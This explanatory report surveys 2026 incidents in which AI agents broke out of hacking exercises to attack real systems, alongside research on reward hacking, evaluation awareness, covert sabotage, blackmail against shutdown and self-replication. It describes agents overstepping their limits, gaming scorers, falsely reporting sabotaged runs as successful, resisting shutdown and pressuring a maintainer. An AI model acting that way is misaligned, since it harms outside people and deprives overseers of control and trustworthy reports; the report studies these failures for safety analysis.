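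Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning", probably aimed at finishing the task. The one-sidedness is good evidence of bias. Lack of ability doesn't explain it, because Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did. But much of the evidence is what models wrote about their own situation, which may not reflect what drove their behaviour.

### Starting an attack and stopping one

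Anthropic replayed the run from several different points and found that timing mattered. The percentages below come from Bot Mutiny's summary.

| Starting point | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early, before the attack | None | Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Early, before the attack | Its own reasoning now noted that real people might be harmed | It began the attack in 13% |
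| Middle or late in the attack | None | It stopped of its own accord in 2% |
| Middle or late in the attack | The record now showed that the developers were real | It stopped in 5% |

Anthropic hypothesizes that the model builds up a kind of "momentum". This fits AISI's result, because AISI restarted the run when Mythos 5 had prepared its malicious change and was about to submit it.

Anthropic's early edit may have worked because it put a worry about harm into the model's own reasoning, rather than because it came early. The late edit instead changed the evidence about who the developers were, and AISI's experiment shows that Mythos 5 could have such evidence and still not act on it. Making the same edit at every point would help separate the two explanations.

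### How other models behaved

Mythos 5 was the worst case, but AISI also put six other models into the same half-finished attack. All except Claude Opus 5.5 frequently continued it in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

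Continuing another model's attack is an unusual situation, so AISI also built 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers recorded whether the agent then attacked someone outside the challenge. They ran each model between 200 and 500 times.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
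|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but Opus 5.5's score is more reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead. Järviniemi and colleagues think this could partly explain why the rate rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. Greater ability can make a model more likely both to try something harmful and to succeed. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low,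 because it ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

GPT-6 Astra's 32% is difficult to interpret because in 89% of its runs the model correctly wrote that the responses it was getting were fabricated, and it might have been more careful on the real internet. Its attacks were still outside the task it had been given, and the AISI incident shows that a model can call a target simulated when the target is a real person.

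### Have newer models improved, or do they recognise the test?

Both organisations found that Claude models released after Mythos 5 did much better. In Anthropic's replays, newer models including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggested one possible cause was better alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as people want. Anthropic's September investigation gave some support for this, as more of this training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

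AISI was less willing to credit the training. In its simulated runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test only 2% of the time, while the newer Claude models raised it much more often. A model that recognises a test may act carefully because of it, and its good score would then be weak evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing. After reading the records of the replayed attack, Järviniemi and colleagues thought this might partly explain why Opus 5.5 never attacked.

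Anthropic's own audits suggest that this kind of recognition can affect what a model does. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) collected the share of audit transcripts in which awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice. It was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for the later Mythos 5.2. cheema complained that Anthropic had given almost no estimate of how far this changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or whether the change was for better or worse.

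The size of the improvement also depends on the test. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 attacked outsiders in 1% or fewer of AISI's simulated challenges. In September, Anthropic had given the same two models a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, and they took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. They did better than Mythos 5 on both tests, so some real improvement is likely. But neither test shows whether the rate in a company's own work would be closer to 1% or to 30%, which the company would want to know before leaving one of these models unattended.

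## Does training or access make a model more inclined to cause harm?

Learning to open another kind of lock doesn't make a locksmith more likely to steal. If AI models were like that, coding skill and internet access would change what a model can do but not how inclined it is to cause harm.

A model gets its skills and its habits from the same training, so practice at coding could also teach it to cut corners. Internet access can put a trained model in situations where exceeding its permissions would help it finish a task, but it doesn't change the model itself.

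### Bad habits learned from code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues tested whether training models on bad code would affect anything besides their programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned several models, giving them extra training on a narrow set of examples, in this case answers containing code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also began to give toxic answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model built for coding.

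Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as teaching material. The second result is more surprising, because the code was still flawed and only the apparent reason for writing it had changed. One explanation is that a model learns to be an assistant that harms people when it is trained to slip flaws into an unsuspecting user's program, but not when it is trained to write the same flaws for a lesson.

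On this evidence, learning to code doesn't make a model malicious. Few developers would train a product on sabotaged code, but they can teach a similar lesson by accident. Much of a modern model's coding ability comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Sometimes a model earns a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by finding the answer key. Researchers call this reward hacking.

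MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether learning this kind of cheating leads to other misbehaviour. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, they let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks taken from the company's real training. The model then misbehaved in other settings too, and attempted sabotage when it worked as a coding agent. When the researchers stated in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but the wider misbehaviour didn't follow. The teaching-material result fits this well, since in both cases the model's other behaviour depended on whether it had learned to do something it wasn't supposed to do.

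Anthropic has since run a comparison closer to the incidents of 2026, using a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. No model could complete the task honestly, and breaking in was so easy that the test measured willingness rather than skill. Eight of Anthropic's production models, including Claude Opus 4.8, never attacked. A variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to be more willing to cheat attacked in 38% of runs, so the extra training probably caused the difference. Because Anthropic encouraged the cheating on purpose, the result shows what such training can do, but not how much of it happens unintentionally.

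### What OpenAI's training rewarded

OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face incident has evidence that training can unintentionally reward agents for getting around limits. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it reach the original, copied it and earned a reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice social media site, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent searched its computer, gave itself administrator rights and changed the time, and it was rewarded too.

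OpenAI reviewed the reasoning its models had written during training and found that cheating increased over the training runs that led to the incident. During one of those runs, the models also became more likely to probe and exploit their surroundings. Most of the cheating was mundane, such as finding an answer on a public website. OpenAI points out that developers often want a model to find shortcuts, so it's hard to distinguish those from cheating during training.

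A rise during training doesn't prove that the rewards caused it, because models also become more capable as they train and so notice more ways to cheat. This objection applies less to Anthropic's comparison of two versions of Opus 4.8. Together, the rise and the comparison are good evidence that flawed coding tasks helped produce the behaviour, and that a developer could reduce it by repairing the tasks while still teaching models to code.

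### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

In July, Anthropic described the three break-ins it had found by then as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that the internet around them was simulated, and Anthropic accepted that they believed this. In September, it withdrew this explanation and wrote that it should have avoided strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

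Anthropic now sees two tendencies in the incidents. *Biased reasoning* means reading evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is already doing. *Recklessness* means continuing a task even when this could cause harm.

The evidence of bias is strongest for Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious package in the public repository for Python software. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 everything the computer had returned to the model during that run, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. So the model could recognise such signs when it saw them separately, but during the run it had clearly done so in only about 1% of its actions.

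Anthropic also replayed parts of these runs with added evidence that the target was real. Anthropic and AISI later did much the same with the GitHub attack.

Technical signs that the target was a real system changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. In replays from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, these signs raised the share in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live computer on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated route in 22% of replays.

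The internal research model stopped attacking when it recognised that its target was a real company, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have carried on indefinitely. The model always stopped when Anthropic inserted into its reasoning a statement that the target was real.

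Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as real and acted on the assumption that it had permission. Adding a record that showed a business several years old made no difference, because it only confirmed that the target was real. In unedited replays, the model acted against the company's site about 69% of the time. A notice on the site saying that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, almost all of which was only reading, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero.

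These results suggest different remedies. Telling Opus 4.7 what it was allowed to touch worked. Instructions also worked on Mythos 5, but their effect faded. A reminder to stay within the task stopped it in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, and in 40% when the model had taken three turns since.

### Pressure to finish

In all four incidents, the model appeared to be trying only to solve the exercise, and in three it turned to the internet only after getting stuck.

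Anthropic replayed the research model's run to test how much being stuck had mattered. It told the model that if a fault had made the task impossible, it could end the run with a valid reason and would not lose marks. Each time, the model quit within four turns of discovering that its target had shut down. In the real run, it had gone on to break into a stranger's system. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to quit of its own accord, and carried on only after the command to quit failed.

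A safe way to give up may therefore reduce harmful behaviour without reducing the model's skill or access. But this depends on the model recognising that it should give up, and a model that reads evidence selectively may not. When Mythos 5 conceded that it might be causing real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it stopped or scaled back in 7% of cases. In 56%, it retracted this and insisted that everything was simulated.

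Anthropic could not trace this bias to a single cause in training. Milder forms appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes and didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that training wasn't steadily rewarding them. In one example, Mythos 5 paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning correctly that it was in "a sandbox anyway". Models do much of their practice on imitation websites, and Anthropic suspects that this makes them too quick to assume that any puzzling situation is another imitation.

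Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Its staff found the version without these exercises much more usable, and the company released that one. Anthropic now calls this a mistake. In a later comparison, it continued training a half-trained Mythos 5 with a wider set of such exercises. The resulting model scored 2.8 on average for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 1 is best, while the released Mythos 5 scored 4.1.

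### Does it happen only when the task is hacking?

All the models in these incidents had a hacking task, so the incidents are weak evidence of how the models would behave as office assistants. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

To find out how common it was, Anthropic built tests in which another AI model simulated the environment. One was the hacking exercise from the previous section, which had no permitted solution. The other used ordinary programming and data tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

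| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempted to leave the sandbox during ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The right-hand column is evidence against part of the objection. Nobody had asked these models to hack anything, yet several tried to leave the sandbox about half the time or more. In OpenAI's case of the social media post, the model had also been given an ordinary task. But trying to leave a sandbox is much less serious than stealing a company's data, so the objection still holds against treating the break-ins as typical.

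Newer models have clearly improved on the ordinary work, but their results on the hacking exercise are mixed. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better on it than Mythos 5, though worse than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which are older and less capable. Mythos 5 looks like an unusually bad model rather than the worst point in a steady trend.

The absolute rates are probably too high, because the AI running the test was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run of the hacking exercise, the model had also correctly written that at least part of the situation was fake.

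### Agents that knew they were out of bounds

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the Hugging Face incident on its premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the task instructions clearly restricted OpenAI's agents to one intended weakness. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but they rarely stopped. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

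About 1,200 agents used the improvised message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. During its busiest period, more than 90% of the agents active on the board took part. Most found the board while looking for a way round an impossible task, so they weren't a random sample of all running agents. Even so, contact with other agents seems to have made overstepping easier. Agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own scores, and some gave up their own chance of success to help the group.

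The most common motive also differed slightly from the one in OpenAI's account. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined at the peak. It classified 97 as seeking information about, or access to, the program that would score them, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. The investigators concluded that learning how to fool the scorer had mattered more than stealing answers.

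On at least one occasion, agents held back from deceiving or pressuring people. An agent with access to someone's email account considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but asked the board first. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. One case can't establish a general reluctance, and Mythos 5 showed none in the UK test. None of the agents told a human about the attack, and a search of about 1,300 transcripts found at most six in which an agent had considered doing so.

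The investigators had only six days and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also found that it often favored the agent whose transcript it was reading, so their account may be too charitable to the agents.

### Models with an inbox

Other experiments give models access to email and files but don't ask them to hack anything. In the best-known experiment, from 2025, a model working with a fictional company's email learned that it was about to be shut down and found a secret it could use against the person responsible. Models from several developers blackmailed that person. The experiments also gave models the chance to commit corporate espionage or let someone die.

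*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) continues this line of research. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent on an AI project, and the project leader had overruled its ethical objection to an experiment. The model secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros, reported that the run had succeeded, and admitted what it had done only when the leader asked pointed questions.

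Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them covertly. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once, and ten other models never did. Many of those ten changed or blocked the experiment without permission but told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in two. Because each model had only 20 runs, one that never interfered covertly could still have a true covert interference rate of up to about 16%.

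In another simulation, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing a company. It helped him send investors a misleading figure and removed the record of a $35,000 payment to him. In a different run, it discovered the deception, ignored his order to stop, and emailed the investors a warning that many people would sympathise with.

These experiments don't show that access creates the inclination, because every model had the email and the tools, and none was tested without them. The experiments also didn't vary how much a model knew about persuasion, so they can't show whether that knowledge makes a model more willing to manipulate people. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures and tailored some of them to particular models, so the failure rates are a poor guide to how often such failures happen in real offices.

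At least one comparable case has occurred outside the laboratory. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts, rejected a code change from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing his decision.

### Improvement and evaluation awareness

Training can also make models less inclined to cause harm. *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026 by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, describes training older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on cases resembling the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits, so a good score alone doesn't show that a model has learned a general lesson.

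In November, Help Net Security reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic said this made its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Besides making a model look safer than it is, evaluation awareness can make it look more dangerous. A model that thinks its target is a dummy may behave worse than usual, as in Anthropic's hacking exercise, because it sees nobody to hurt. The measured rate of misbehaviour is an average of two rates:

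measured rate = s × (rate when the model suspects a test) + (1 − s) × (rate when it doesn't)

Here *s* is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test. For example, if a model suspected a test in 90% of runs and always behaved well in those, but misbehaved in 31% of the others, its measured rate would be 3.1%, the same as Mythos 5.2's. Its rate in real work, where it had no reason to suspect a test, could be ten times higher. The true figures for Mythos 5.2 may be very different, but the measured rate alone isn't enough to rule out a gap this large.

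Researchers can compare the runs in which a model mentions that it might be in a test with the runs in which it doesn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned this possibility in 12 of its 20 runs of the research simulation. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, which is almost no difference, though the numbers are tiny. A model can also suspect a test without writing it down, which would put some of the suspicious runs in the wrong group. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes, and that propensities might change suddenly as models grow larger.

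## How likely is the chain to run all the way to catastrophe?

The incidents of 2026 all ended with the agents stopped and the damage limited. A catastrophe would be far larger. Anthropic uses the word for the most severe harms AI could cause, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". For a break-in like the one at Hugging Face to lead to harm on that scale, an agent would normally have to do four more things:

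1. keep running where its operators can't switch it off
2. obtain money and computing power
3. survive other people's attempts to shut it down
4. reach something whose failure would harm many people, such as a power grid or a payment system

The public evidence gets thinner towards the end of this list.

### Running out of reach

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and it runs on whichever computers hold them. When an agent breaks into another company's network, its weights stay where they were. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that in the Hugging Face attack, the agents' weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, so if all else had failed, someone could have found the machines and shut them down.

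To get out of reach, a model would need autonomous replication, which means copying itself to other computers and keeping itself running there without human help. In 2025, the AI Security Institute introduced RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of the necessary skills. On 15 of them, the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This is a generous standard, because a 7% chance of success on each attempt is enough to meet it.

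The AI Security Institute later reported results on 11 of the tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves on new computers and staying there. The institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to.

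RepliBench tests each skill separately. In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in California, published a test of the whole sequence. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* measured how often an agent could break into a practice computer and leave a working copy of a model on it. The results below exclude runs in which the model refused.

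| Model | Released | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% across models released nine months apart. But the practice computers were easy targets with no defences, and the researchers had told the models to replicate.

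The Claude and GPT models also copied a different model instead of themselves, because their developers keep their weights private. The researchers had them copy Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, whose weights anyone can download. An agent that did this in the real world would leave behind a different model with the same instructions, and that model might be less capable or less willing to continue. To copy itself, Claude would first have to steal its own weights from Anthropic, which should be much harder than breaking into an undefended practice computer.

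Open models don't face this obstacle. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B copied its own weights in 16 of 48 runs, the same rate as GPT-5.4. In one demonstration, its copies made further copies, spreading through three more computers in under three hours without human help. In separate tests, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of attempts on the first computer, 9% on the second and 6% on the third.

Two studies from September 2025 tested self-replication, though in older models. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) found significant obstacles to lasting self-replication, including models losing track of earlier work and making poor decisions when several agents worked together. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested whether 21 models would copy themselves while trying to keep a busy service running. The smallest Llama 3.1 model never did, while the largest did in 80% of runs and exceeded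 three copies in 40% of runs. The models already controlled the computers in this test, so the results are little evidence of whether they could break in. They do show that a model may replicate just to get its work done, without wanting to escape.

While these scores rose, AI companies gave replication less weight in their formal rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy originally listed it as a trigger for stronger safeguards. Anthropic downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it can no longer delay a release. In its risk reports, Anthropic still assesses the danger of a model escaping with its own weights as one of eight pathways to catastrophe.

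### Money and computing power

Obtaining money and computing power was among the models' better skills on RepliBench, but those tests were simplified. Claude Mythos 5 couldn't even get enough money for a phone number during the attack through the public repository for Python software that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. That failure is weak evidence about what a determined model could do, because Mythos 5 found a way to continue without paying.

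A model that is good at hacking may not need money, since it can run on other people's computers. Few computers would be suitable, though. The larger Qwen model in Palisade's tests needed two specialised data-centre chips, and the smaller one needed one similar chip. Such chips are expensive, so their owners have good reason to watch for unauthorised use.

### Avoiding shutdown

The best evidence on shutdown comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust.

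METR's *Progress Report* (June 2026) concludes that agents could not have hidden a sizeable rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. The agents were excellent at software projects whose results are easy to check, but much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and predicting what an opponent would do, which are the skills needed to survive a shutdown attempt.

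METR expected the agents' position to improve substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. It stood by its conclusions, although the companies had considerable influence over what METR could publish. Each company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its private information, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor especially relevant.

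The Hugging Face incident broadly fits METR's findings. OpenAI took weeks to recognise the problem, but nothing in its account suggests the agents could resist once staff began stopping the tests.

OpenAI would have had much less power over copies on other people's computers, because defenders would have to find and disable every one. If a copy succeeded in 6% of its attempts to make another, as in the last stage of Palisade's tests, it would need about 17 attempts, on average, to produce one new copy. The copies would eventually die out if defenders usually removed each one before it had made that many attempts, but their number would grow if defenders usually took longer. The success rate would be lower against well-protected computers, which would give defenders more time.

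### Reaching something many people depend on

No public experiment has measured how often an agent that got this far could go on to cause mass harm. The closest is probably the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on an industrial control system, which Claude Mythos Preview sometimes completed. But gaining control of one undefended system isn't the same as causing a disaster. For example, operators of a real plant may be able to shut equipment down by hand.

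People may already have given an agent access to important systems, so it may not have to break in. The AI Security Institute reports that companies increasingly use agents in critical infrastructure and trust them with jobs such as transferring valuable assets. A serious mistake or overreach in such a job could harm many people even if the agent never copied itself or evaded shutdown.

Anthropic's risk reports mostly concern a slower route, in which a model does damage from inside an AI company or a government. It might tamper with safety research or hide a weakness in code that a later model could exploit. This wouldn't cause a catastrophe by itself, but it could make one more likely. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that serious damage of this kind would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did important technical work with very little human oversight. The likelihood would also depend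 on whether the models had dangerous goals and how closely people monitored them.

The four-step chain is therefore only one route to catastrophe. An estimate for that chain leaves out the risk from every other route.

### One in 100,000

A simple calculation shows how the four steps combine. Start with a run in which an agent has already broken out of its limits, as in the Hugging Face attack. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of getting out of its operators' reach. If it does, it has a 10% chance of obtaining enough money and computing power, then a 5% chance of avoiding shutdown, and finally a 1% chance of reaching something whose failure causes a catastrophe:

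0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00001

That is one in 100,000. A million such runs would produce ten catastrophes on average. Nobody has measured any of these four numbers, so the calculation can't tell us how likely a catastrophe is.

The estimate depends heavily on the starting point. If only one run in 1,000 involved a break-out, a million ordinary runs would produce 1,000 break-outs and an expected 0.01 catastrophes. Errors in the individual steps also multiply. If each of the four chances were three times higher than estimated, the total would be 81 times higher.

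### When the steps depend on one another

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps works if each one is the chance of success among agents that have completed all the earlier steps. If someone instead estimates each step separately for an average agent, the product can be far from the true probability.

Suppose only one agent in five is good enough at hacking to complete any of the four steps. These skilled agents have a 100% chance at the first step, 50% at the second, 25% at the third and 5% at the fourth. Averaged over all agents, the chances are still 20%, 10%, 5% and 1%. But the skilled agents complete all four steps 0.625% of the time, and they are a fifth of the total, so the overall chance is 0.125%, or one in 800. Multiplying the four averages gives one in 100,000, which is too low by a factor of 125 because the same skill helps at every step.

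Defences can depend on one another too. Suppose a monitoring team has two opportunities to stop an agent and misses 10% of agents at each. If the two misses are unrelated, 1% of agents get past both, but if whatever hides an agent the first time also hides it the second time, 10% do. But a single good defence can help at several steps. If it halved the chance of success at three of the four steps, the overall chance would fall to an eighth of what it was.

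| Assumption | Chance per break-out | Expected catastrophes in a million break-outs |
|---|---|---|
| The original four numbers | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Every step three times as likely | About 1 in 1,200 | 810 |
| Every step a third as likely | About 1 in 8 million | 0.12 |
| The same averages, but only one agent in five is skilled | 1 in 800 | 1,250 |
| A new defence halves three of the steps | 1 in 800,000 | 1.25 |

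Sometimes success at one step makes the next one harder. An agent that takes over thousands of computers gains power, but it also leaves far more evidence for investigators to find. METR's conclusion that agents couldn't hide a sizeable rogue deployment suggests that gaining power did conflict with staying hidden in early 2026. When steps conflict like this, multiplying separate estimates of their probabilities could overstate the risk.

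Anthropic's own assessment has a similar problem. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the method in the company's August 2026 risk report. For each of several types of misalignment, Anthropic multiplies the probability that it occurs, the harm expected if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Anthropic argues that most of these numbers are low.

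Many of those arguments rely on the claim that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. If a model could do this, Anthropic's failure to find serious misalignment would be much weaker evidence that there was none. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Several of the low numbers could therefore be wrong at the same time.

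### The case for serious concern

People who take the risk seriously mostly point to how fast the earlier steps are becoming easier. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, told The Guardian that the world was rapidly approaching a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI". His reason, quoted in Landymore's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, is that such an AI could copy itself to thousands of computers around the world. Palisade's results support the claim about speed, but they don't show that models can already spread this way against real defences.

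After the Hugging Face attack, the think tank CNAS (2026) argued that AI capabilities were advancing faster than people's ability to control them. It also warned that companies may not report every incident they find, and quoted an OpenAI employee who had told TIME that related incidents had "been happening for a while". If that is right, the public record is incomplete, so the lack of a worse public case is only somewhat reassuring.

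Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* cites further details from Reuters in response to people who had dismissed the attack as marketing. These include notes that an OpenAI agent had apparently left for future versions of itself about getting free of the company's constraints. Reuters couldn't establish whether the notes were connected to the attack. In Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" says these incidents are alarming, but not because of the damage so far, which is limited and far smaller than the technology's benefits.

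The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rates the incidents at Level 2 on a 0-to-5 scale of loss of control because they had spread from test environments to real systems and showed several warning signs at once. The institute also notes that Hugging Face was an unusual victim because it is an AI company that uses AI in its own defence. This probably made the intrusion easier to detect, and a less well-defended organisation could have suffered much greater damage.

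Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice a serious problem in time. The company argues that a model would have to make many attempts to cause a catastrophe, and that its monitoring would probably catch at least one. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic didn't notice its own models' break-ins until the events at OpenAI prompted it to look. This is a strong objection to relying on detection, but it is weaker evidence about Anthropic's most sensitive internal systems, which may have better monitoring than an outside partner's test.

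He also thinks Anthropic concentrates too much on deliberate harm. In his view, most of the harm in the OpenAI case was a side effect of the agents pursuing their task. Agents in more important jobs could do greater damage in the same way, so the lack of any aim of becoming independent is only partly reassuring.

### The case against

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the best-known sceptical position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under their control, and argue that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They reject the idea that AI decides its own future. They also expect organisations to require a system to work reliably in minor jobs before trusting it with important ones, so a badly behaved system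 would fail long before it had much power.

The incidents give this view some support, because ordinary defences did much to contain them. The store for Python software removed a malicious package within an hour, Hugging Face detected its intruder, and a student and a project maintainer stopped the attack on GitHub. The Institute for Security and Technology found three conditions common to all the incidents: some safety classifiers were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. Companies can change all three without a scientific breakthrough.

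But requiring a system to earn access doesn't help much if the system can take it, as OpenAI's agents did when they got into Hugging Face's servers, which OpenAI had never trusted them to access. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from early 2026, objects more broadly, suggesting that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and that the essay underestimates the changes superintelligent AI could bring. The two sides disagree partly because they have different systems in mind, and no system in the incidents was close to superintelligent.

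Other commentators accepted that the incidents were serious but disagreed about what had gone wrong. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier concluded from the prompt used in the AI Security Institute's test that the models had found loopholes in the rules instead of breaking them, like a genie that grants a wish too literally. Joshua Achiam, formerly of OpenAI, blamed the world's dependence on badly written software. On either view, familiar work such as writing better instructions and fixing old code could reduce the danger.

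The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complicated, tightly connected systems will sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw. This makes the attack look less like a rebellion, but it isn't very comforting, since Perrow thought such accidents were close to inevitable. Experts interviewed about Palisade's results for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks than about a model acting on its own.

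The best evidence for the sceptics is that no public incident shows a model pursuing lasting independence. METR wrote in June that, outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. Anthropic says the models in its incidents kept trying to solve their exercises throughout, and the Institute for Security and Technology found the same focus on the task in the other cases. Models did blackmail someone to avoid being shut down in 2025 experiments, which Lynch and colleagues followed up in 2026, but those were artificial scenarios of the kind METR excluded.

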